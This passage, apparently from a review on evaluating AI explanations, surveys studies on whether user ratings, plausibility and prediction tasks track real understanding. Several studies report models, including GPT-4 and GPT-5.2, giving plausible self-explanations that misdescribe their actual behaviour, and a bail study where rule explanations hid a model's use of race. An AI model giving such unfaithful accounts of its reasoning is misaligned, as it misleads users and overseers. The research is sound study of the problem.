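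Researchers can best test whether ratings track understanding when they know how accurate the explanations are. Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific and showed them curves made of 200 points. Each curve was a random line with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. The AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The random line had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants couldn't easily find the added one by eye.

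A heatmap over the curve highlighted the part responsible for the AI's answer, but participants had to work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The highlighted part was equally likely to be anywhere on the curve for either class, so its position didn't reveal the answer.

Baer and colleagues didn't use a real AI but generated the curves and the answers from the same rule, which let them control how correct the heatmaps were. One group saw heatmaps that marked the right part of the curve. Three other groups saw heatmaps shifted sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the highlighted area was correct. Participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 training curves, learning the right answer after each, and then on 20 test curves without feedback. They saw heatmaps throughout. At the end, they described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements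 about the explanations.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who stated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent correctness than with fully correct heatmaps. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, since the data were compatible with a loss of 15 percentage points or a gain of 2. Participants also differed widely around the averages. With correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the answers, while many others stayed near chance. At the two lowest levels of correctness, nobody predicted more than 75 percent.

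Perceived understanding fell much less. With correct heatmaps, 59 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 percent correctness, 40 percent still agreed, and at 55 percent correctness, 37 percent did, although average accuracy was close to chance. These participants had received feedback on 20 training predictions, so they could have noticed that they were mostly guessing. Unlike Chromik's participants, they never saw a total score.

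Some of the 40 percent of participants who said they understood the AI may have meant only that they knew it used the highlighted part of the curve. They would have been honestly answering an easier question, like someone who says she understands a zipper because she can use one. But anyone who read that 40 percent of participants understood the AI would assume they could do more than that.

Averaged over the four groups, none of the five ratings correlated with accuracy at more than 0.24. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most were near zero when the heatmaps were less correct. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be least informative when explanations are flawed, which is when they would matter most.

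The correlations at the two lowest levels are weak evidence for this, because there was little real difference in accuracy for the ratings to track. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, luck alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the variation was probably luck. At 85 percent correctness the standard deviation was 17.9 points, and most of the ratings still failed to track it. This is better evidence, though with 51 people a correlation near zero has a margin of error of almost 0.3 in either direction. For the lowest levels, the share of people who claimed to understand is more telling than the correlations.

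Baer and colleagues note that earlier studies found a similar gap between self-reports and behavior. They cite Chromik's study, Hase and Bansal's study of how people rate explanations, and a study of trust and preference by Buçinca and colleagues. They also describe a 2026 study in which Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods and found that the best method differed depending on whether they used self-reports, tests of participants or computed metrics.

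### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The five statements came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues (2023) that many researchers use to evaluate explanations. According to Baer and colleagues, nobody has validated the scale psychometrically. Validation usually involves checking that the items measure one thing, that people answer consistently, and that the scores relate to other measures as they should. Baer and colleagues therefore treated the ratings as exploratory and reported each item separately. They left out the scale's other two items, which assume participants know how to use the model or how accurate it is.

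The five ratings correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83. Researchers often summarize this kind of agreement with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, a standard version of the formula is

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five items and an average correlation in that range, alpha is between 0.90 and 0.96. Many researchers consider 0.7 acceptable, so the scale did very well by this criterion. But alpha measures only how consistent the answers are across items. A participant who likes the heatmaps may agree that they are helpful, detailed and complete, and also that she understands the AI. Her answers would be consistent even if she were guessing on every curve.

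High scores on all five items are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Asking more questions of the same kind would reduce the effect of careless answers, but it wouldn't help if participants overestimate their understanding on every question.

The ratings on separate items can't show how well anyone predicts the AI, but a designer could still use them to improve the display. Participants rated detail and completeness lowest, and fewer than 35 percent of those with correct heatmaps agreed that the explanations seemed complete. The low ratings were reasonable, because the heatmaps showed which regions the AI relied on but not which features it responded to there.

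### Predicting the AI without stating its rule

Some people also predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 people with correct heatmaps who predicted at least 80 percent of the answers, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Wrong patterns described in the study included the curve's overall trend and the location of the highlighted area.

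The 11 people who predicted well without stating the rule had almost certainly learned something, because a person who guesses has only a 0.6 percent chance of getting at least 16 of 20 questions right. Among 51 people guessing, the expected number with such a score would be 0.3. The 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the curves were abstract and they wrote only short answers. The answers were also hard to classify, and the two researchers who coded them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. Or participants may have learned to associate certain highlighted shapes with each class without forming an accurate idea of what the AI was doing. Baer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and suggest having participants think aloud or interviewing them afterwards.

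A high prediction score therefore doesn't show that people know why the AI answers as it does. Someone who knows the rule can work out that turning the peak into a valley will change the answer from A to B, but someone with only a feel for the shapes might not. Researchers who want to claim that participants know the rule should ask them to state it, and could add counterfactual questions for those who find it hard to describe. People who can state the rule don't always predict well, though. At 85 percent correctness, 9 of the 17 people who stated it predicted fewer than 80 percent of the answers, possibly because their heatmaps partly covered the wrong area.

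Baer and colleagues planned their accuracy comparisons in advance, but their analyses of ratings and stated rules were exploratory. Every group saw heatmaps, so we don't know how many people would have claimed to understand the AI without one. The simulated AI was always right and followed a simple rule, whereas real models make mistakes and real explanations can fail in ways other than a sideways shift. About one in nine participants described only the heatmap, not the curve, which suggests that some had trouble with the format. The study shows that perceived understanding can remain fairly common when people can hardly predict a model, but not how often this happens with real models.

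### What ratings are good for

The best reason to collect ratings is that they bear on whether people will adopt a tool. An engineer who finds an explanation confusing will probably stop looking at it, and then even an accurate explanation can't help her. Participants are also the best source of information about their own reactions. If most of them call a display cluttered, researchers learn of a problem that a prediction test might not reveal.

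People who say they would use a tool may not actually use it. Researchers who care about adoption can give people the tool and check whether they still open it a month later, but popularity isn't evidence of understanding. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may only make a system feel more trustworthy, without improving understanding or performance. If people prefer tools that make them feel knowledgeable, a misleading explanation could spread faster than an accurate one that shows how complicated the model is.

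Ratings have tracked performance or quality under some conditions. In Baer's study, they were moderately related to accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, mainly among people who predicted well. Trust ratings reflected the failures of a classifier that was almost always wrong. Chromik's participants adjusted their ratings after seeing their scores. In practice, though, researchers often don't know how correct their explanations are, and users aren't tested and shown the answers. Users are more like Chromik's participants after they had explored the loan model but before they learned how badly they predicted it.

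Researchers can make ratings of understanding more useful by collecting them before and after participants see their test results. The difference shows how much people overestimated their understanding, which matters for any tool meant to help them catch mistakes. The procedure may also help participants assess their own understanding. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85 percent of the moderated group and 69 percent of the Prolific group agreed that it had.

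## Plausible explanations and accurate predictions

People who misjudge their own understanding could still judge explanations well. A participant may not know how well she understands a loan model but still notice that one explanation of it is careful and another is nonsense. Many researchers therefore ask participants to rate the explanation itself, for example on how well it shows why the model gave its answer. Premise 4 holds for these ratings only if people tend to rate accurate explanations of the model highest.

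### Convincing and accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

A model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode and ignore her income. "Her income is too low" would then be a plausible explanation but not a faithful one. Many people would give the faithful explanation, "Her postcode starts with 7", a low rating because it's a bad reason to refuse a loan, even though that is a fault in the model rather than in the explanation.

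Some methods produce plausible explanations by design. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations people have written. It learns to write what a person would write, but the text isn't guaranteed to match how the model reached its answer. They think this could be especially harmful in court, where a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believe a convincing but false reason for it.

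Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers shouldn't measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility.

They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people do a task with its help. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning. If a study showed people these highlights on test items and asked them to predict the model's answers, the highlights would also reveal the model's answer to anyone who knew the correct one.

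### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal collected ratings and predictions from the same people, which let them check whether the explanations people rated highly were the ones that helped them predict. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took the tests in person, after training and a screening test, and gave 2,166 responses.

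The students predicted the answers of neural networks on two tasks. One was to decide whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other was to decide from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation, though ten students came back for a second session with a different kind and the other task:

- LIME listed the five words or features with the most influence on the answer, with a weight for each.
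- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same answer very likely.
- The prototype method showed the most similar example the model had learned from, and the features that made it similar.
- The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the answer flipped.
- The composite method combined the other four.

In the forward test, students predicted the model's answers before and after studying explanations of other examples. In the counterfactual test, they predicted its answers to edited inputs twice, first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original answer beside each item. The model's answer stayed the same for half of the edited inputs, so always predicting "no change" would score 50 percent.

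The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations, with the margin of error for a 95 percent confidence interval. Each response counts twice, once under its data type and once under its test type.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
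| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two gains were statistically significant: 11.25 points for LIME on the income data (p = .014) and 9.53 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). Even these are uncertain, because with twenty comparisons some will look significant by luck. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least two results below .05 would be

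1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.26

A standard correction for twenty comparisons would require a p-value below .0025, and neither result is close to that. This threshold is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap.

The other eighteen results don't show that the explanations were useless. The composite method's effect on accuracy for film reviews could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. With a typical margin of error of 10 points, an explanation would have to improve accuracy by about 14 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Each combination of method and task had only about four test sessions on average. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide intervals.

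Scores in the counterfactual test rose with all five methods, by 6 points on average, while the average change in the forward test was close to zero. This may be because students could see the explanation during the counterfactual test but had to remember it during the forward test, which some said was difficult. Practice may also have raised the scores, since no group repeated the tests without explanations.

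### Did the ratings predict anything?

Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite method received the highest average ratings on both tasks. On the income data, LIME improved accuracy the most, but the composite method, which had the second-highest rating (5.10), improved it by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal then tested whether students were more likely to predict an answer correctly when they had rated the explanation higher. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 changed the expected accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and by between −2.6 and +5.3 on the income data. They report no evidence that ratings predict correctness, but add that they haven't shown there is no association.

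If each step on the scale were worth 5 points, accuracy would be about 20 points higher for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 2, and ratings would be quite useful. The analysis also measures whether a student was right, not whether the explanation helped her. She may like an explanation and answer correctly because the question was easy. The study therefore gives no reason to trust ratings, but it is weak evidence that they are worthless.

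One example from the study shows how an explanation can seem reasonable and still not help. A model classified this review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor's explanation was the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave students no basis for predicting the change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

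### When language models explain themselves

Language models can easily write fluent, plausible explanations of their own answers, but it is hard to check whether those explanations are faithful. Many tests remove the words an explanation mentions and measure whether the answer changes, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing tests don't suit explanations written by the model itself.

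In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023; not the team that proved the theorems about intuitions) used counterfactual simulation instead. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Language models then wrote related questions that the explanation might answer, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.

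Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam read the explanation and judged which answer it implied to each question, using common sense for anything it left out. For the pork belly question, the implied answer is yes. The researchers dropped any question for which the explanation implied no answer, then asked GPT-4 the rest. GPT-4 answered no about the pork belly. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled people about what GPT-4 would do.

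The researchers scored each explanation on two measures:

precision = (questions where the model gives the implied answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between questions with an implied answer)

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83 percent. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated, so a general explanation was about as likely as a specific one to predict the model's answers correctly.

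Chen and colleagues tested two models on answering factual yes-or-no questions and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. Each model gave its explanation either before or after its answer. For the second task, they replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4 after checking that it agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other.

| Model and order | Precision on factual questions | Precision on choosing a reply |
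|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, explanation first | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, answer first | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, answer first | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Explaining first made little difference, although one might expect reasoning that comes before the answer to reveal more about how the model reached it.

The study has no baseline condition, so its precision of about 80 percent is hard to interpret. The models answered 76 percent of the original factual questions correctly, so a person who knew the right answers could have predicted the models' answers about that often without reading any explanation, though the follow-up questions may have been easier or harder. The explanations did affect people's predictions. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent. This shows that a bad explanation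 can mislead people, but not how much a normal one adds to what they already know.

### Plausibility and precision

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, based on factual correctness and logical coherence. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and order. They calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across the four, then averaged it over all the questions. The average correlation was 0.012, or 0.021 using rank correlation. This suggests that choosing the most plausible of the four explanations would have given no higher precision than choosing one at random.

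Random error in the measurements could hide a real correlation. Raters agreed only moderately about plausibility, with a correlation of about 0.39 between them, and each precision score came from a handful of questions. But the error would have to be extreme. If the reliability of the plausibility ratings was 0.39 and that of the precision scores was only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as about

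0.5 × √(0.39 × 0.3) = 0.17

This is far above the measured value. A better objection is that capable models wrote all four explanations to support their own answers, so the explanations may have differed little in plausibility. Explanations of answers the models had not chosen had very low precision and probably seemed less plausible too, so including them might have raised the correlation. The result shows that people can't pick the more precise of several fluent explanations, but they may still be able to recognize a very bad one.

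### What studies of newer models have found

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and added the missing baseline. They criticize the 2023 method's invented follow-up questions, some of which depend on facts the explanation never mentions. For example, a model might answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explain this by giving both weights. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill then tests whether people can guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

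Mayne and colleagues instead took pairs of similar cases from real datasets, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two features. A model judged the first patient and explained its answer, and five other language models predicted its judgment of the second patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

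normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75 to 82 percent, the normalized gain is 7 of a possible 25 points, or 28 percent. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalized gains of 11 to 37 percent.

To see how much of this came from a model's knowledge of itself, the researchers replaced its explanations with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 percent for Claude 4.5. In all five families, about nine tenths of the benefit remained. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the tenth that was lost, which is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the result also shows that an explanation can be quite useful for prediction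 even if its author has no access to the model's reasoning. The models may use similar criteria, or the predictors may benefit from any sensible discussion of the case.

In 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. Many people would find the principle plausible, but it doesn't describe what the model does.

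These predictors were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanations. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct answers in 700. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Language models gained 15 to 32 percentage points on average on the same task, depending on the model's strength and the kind of explanation. They also matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60 percent of the time, so they were poor substitutes for people in this task.

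Hong and Roth describe how a persuasive explanation can lead people to predict a model's behavior incorrectly. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would judge police officers to be in danger. The inference was natural but wrong, and she had predicted correctly before she read the explanation.

Results also vary with the task and the type of explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarize news but left much more room for improvement on medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that describe a model's internal activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved a language model's judgments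 of whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behavior. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior but almost never stated that one caused the other.

Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Hong and Roth had people rate plausibility, so the evidence for a near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision still comes only from the two older models. The confidence ratings are the closest recent evidence from people, and they also rose much more than accuracy.

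### A biased model that seems fair

People can deliberately use plausible explanations to make a model seem better than it is. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students wanted it to consider past jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates.

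They also wrote three sets of rules that imitated the model. Each set had a fidelity of at least 97 percent, meaning that it gave the same prediction as the model for at least that share of defendants. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
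|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so luck could easily explain the difference between 70 and 88 percent. It can't explain the much larger gap between these two groups and the other two. The students' written reasons show that they were mainly checking for race and gender. This was sensible, but the rules misled them despite a warning that the explanations were only correlational.

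The rules could imitate the model without mentioning race because other facts in the data are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the imitation can be perfect. If two features always have the same value and the model uses one of them, a rule that uses the other instead will match the model on every case in the data.

This problem affects prediction tests as well as ratings. A student who memorized the last set of rules could predict the model's output correctly for 98 percent of defendants while wrongly believing that the model ignored race. Researchers could expose the mistake by changing only a defendant's race and asking the student whether the model's prediction would change.

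### Choosing explanations by human approval

Developers often use human approval to choose between outputs. They may show people several explanations and keep the favorite, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. If approval depends only on plausibility, both procedures reward convincing explanations whether or not they are accurate.

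The correlation measured by Chen and colleagues gives a sense of how little selection might help. The highest-rated of four explanations will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean in plausibility. If the correlation with precision is 0.02, and precision has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the expected improvement in precision is

0.02 × 1.03 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points

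Anyone who judged the method by its ratings would see a large improvement. Selecting explanations by approval can also make them worse if the truth is unwelcome. If Lakkaraju and Bastani had kept the description that people approved of most, they would have chosen one that hid the model's use of race and gender, and rejected the one that gave the model's actual rules.

Chen and colleagues warn that RLHF may therefore fail to make explanations more precise. They inferred this from a correlation among existing explanations and didn't train a model to test it. Training can also change a model in ways that selecting from a fixed set of explanations can't. Mayne and colleagues examined versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of its training and found signs that faithfulness increased during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training includes more than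 learning from approval, so this doesn't show that approval caused the improvement, but it counts against the idea that learning from approval must make explanations less faithful.

### Raters who can check

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can't judge faithfulness seems too strong if raters can use the model. A rater can ask GPT-4 about pork belly and notice that its answer contradicts its explanation without understanding how GPT-4 works. Raters who check this way could give high ratings to explanations that predict the model's behavior, and selecting explanations by those ratings would then reward accurate prediction as well as plausibility.

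A little evidence from people supports this. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore the bail model with an interactive tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six said they would trust the model, close to the 9.1 percent among students who had seen the model itself. With six people, though, the true share could be anything from almost none to more than half. The students were also exploring explanations rather than testing the model directly, and they benefited from a tool that gave accurate information about race.

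Karvonen and colleagues use a more direct check, with a language model as the investigator. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", were causing the error, the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". The error then occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation with several such experiments costs about one or two dollars. The researchers found many of the investigator's written explanations compelling but thought they were probably often incomplete or partly wrong, so they used only the measured outcomes to score predictions.

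They also trained models on both kinds of data. Training on the outcomes of these experiments made models better at predicting how edits would change their own behavior, including on new kinds of prompts. Training on the written explanations gave mixed results. But checking has to cover enough situations. Karvonen and colleagues report that a training method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points in tests with a hint planted in the prompt, but only 2 points on more general questions.

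Human raters would face a similar limitation, because they can only run the tests they think of. A rater who reads that an applicant's income was too low might test the loan model with a higher income and discover that its answer didn't change. She would be much less likely to try another postcode. Researchers could measure how much checking helps by having two groups rate the same explanations, one with access to the model and one without. They could then compare how well each group's ratings predict the explanations' precision on questions neither group has seen.

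## Proxy tasks and actual decisions

When researchers ask participants to predict a model's outputs, they are often using prediction as a proxy for the task people actually need to do. A doctor using a diagnostic model can read its diagnosis on the screen, but she needs to decide whether to believe it. An engineer whose model keeps mislabeling buses needs to find out why and fix it. Premise 5 is that what participants show on the proxy task carries over to the actual one.

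### Judging the fat in a meal

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran one experiment with a proxy task and another with an actual task, using the same 24 photographs of meals in both. For each meal, a simulated AI, which the researchers set up to be right 75 percent of the time, decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate.

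Participants who saw explanations got four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar for twelve of the meals, and a list of the main ingredients it had recognized for the other twelve. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, one list named avocados and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets.

In the proxy task, 183 people on Mechanical Turk saw each meal's real fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. When asked which AI they would rather use to judge the fat in food, 62 percent chose the one that gave examples.

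In the actual task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations. People without help were right 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Recommendations alone raised this to 68 percent, and explanations added another six points, bringing it to 74 percent, although participants would have scored 75 percent by accepting every recommendation.

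| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: participants who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Actual task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Actual task: participants who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

In the actual task, most people preferred the ingredient lists. They also trusted the lists more and found them more helpful, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when using them.

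Which kind leads to better decisions overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, people's accuracy is

with examples: 0.78*a* + 0.63(1 − *a*)

with ingredients: 0.81*a* + 0.48(1 − *a*)

When the AI is right 75 percent of the time, as in the experiment, this gives nearly equal results, 74 percent for examples and 73 percent for ingredients. Ingredients do better once the AI is right more than about 83 percent of the time. That threshold is only illustrative, because the three-point advantage for ingredients when the AI was right could easily be due to chance.

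### Attention to explanations

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different results because a proxy task, which asks people to predict what the AI will say, forces them to study the explanation. People making an actual decision can ignore the explanation, and many will, because they avoid mental effort when they can.

In the proxy task, 61 percent of participants said ingredient lists required more thinking than examples. People who had to study every explanation might well prefer the easier kind. In the actual task, participants could skip a demanding list and accept the AI's recommendation, which would explain why they missed more of its mistakes. They may also have thought an AI with more demanding explanations was more competent.

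A third study gives this account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues think having to talk about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. If only 37 percent of such people preferred examples, as in the online version of the task, there would be about a 2 percent chance of at least eight out of eleven preferring them. But these participants differed from the crowdworkers in more than the instruction to think aloud. They also tended to agree with the AI's mistakes more often when it gave examples, the opposite of the online result.

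None of the three studies measured how much attention people paid. Researchers could hide the explanation behind a button and count how often participants open it. They could also record how long each decision takes, as *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did while people predicted which students would drop out.

### How far the result goes

The change in preference is too large for sampling error to be a plausible explanation. Ingredients received 38 percent of the votes in one experiment and 63 percent in the other, a 25-point gap that is more than three times its standard error. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and report the same main results.

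But the researchers recruited the two samples separately, and the experiments differed in more than the task. Only the proxy participants saw the real fat content. Participants in the actual task saw explanations that also stated the AI's recommendation, and they were paid $5 instead of $2. Any of these differences could have affected what people preferred, and repeating the experiments unchanged would not separate their effects from the task's. The study also covers only one topic, with an AI whose errors the researchers chose.

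The two kinds of explanation tied on the proxy task, so it missed a difference that mattered in the actual task. The tie doesn't show that prediction accuracy ranks explanations in the wrong order, but missing the difference is a serious failure for a test meant to help researchers choose between explanations. A different prediction test might have done better. The participants knew each meal's real fat content and the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so they could have scored 75 percent by always predicting that the AI would be right. They scored 64 percent, and no group made predictions without explanations, so the result is little evidence of what either kind of explanation taught them.

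Participants' preferences are harder to reconcile with the usual summary of the study, in which the proxy task misleads and the actual task corrects it. Researchers who wanted an explanation that helps people catch mistakes would have chosen correctly by following preferences in the proxy task, but wrongly by following them in the actual task. Even when the task is realistic, people's opinions are not a good substitute for measuring how well they perform.

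Explanations don't always help people catch an AI's errors, even when the task is a real decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.67 percent of the time at both stages. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81 to 62.04 percent. The study found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right, but the confidence interval included considerable effects in either direction. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzed ten datasets of human decisions, reports that expert dermatologists did no better when the advice came with an explanation.

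### Fraud analysts

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who reviewed real orders from an online shop, and reported that the explanations made the analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the same kinds of explanation, but on new orders and under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. This gave them a rare opportunity to see how much the details of a realistic study matter.

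The shop's model gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, so the analysts mainly see the uncertain cases in between. In the earlier experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent and the analysts could only accept or reject them. In the new one, 15 percent were fraudulent, as in practice, and the analysts could also pass an order to a senior colleague. The researchers used 500 orders per condition, up from 200 or 300. They also added two control conditions, one with random features as the "explanation" and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

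Their other major change was to measure lost revenue as well as accuracy. Blocking a legitimate order can lose the sale and perhaps the customer. Approving a fraudulent one means refunding the card's owner, losing the goods, and possibly attracting more fraud. With the weights the researchers chose, a legitimate order for $100 is worth $400 to the shop, including future purchases. Blocking it costs $80 on average, and approving a fraudulent order for $100 costs $300. Their measure is

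percent dollar regret = (revenue lost through wrong decisions) / (revenue possible with perfect decisions)

This can differ greatly from accuracy. If 15 percent of orders are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85 percent of the time. But if all orders are the same size, she loses (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4) = 13 percent of the possible revenue.

The share of fraudulent orders in the test also affects the result. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch 65 percent of frauds instead of 50, but also block 15 percent of legitimate orders instead of 10. If half of the orders are fraudulent, accuracy rises by 5 points. If only 15 percent are, accuracy falls by 2 points, because most orders are then legitimate. With the researchers' weights, though, the shop would still gain about $3.35 per $100 order. Scores on a balanced test therefore don't show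 how much an explanation is worth in use.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score with TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score with LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
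| Score with random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

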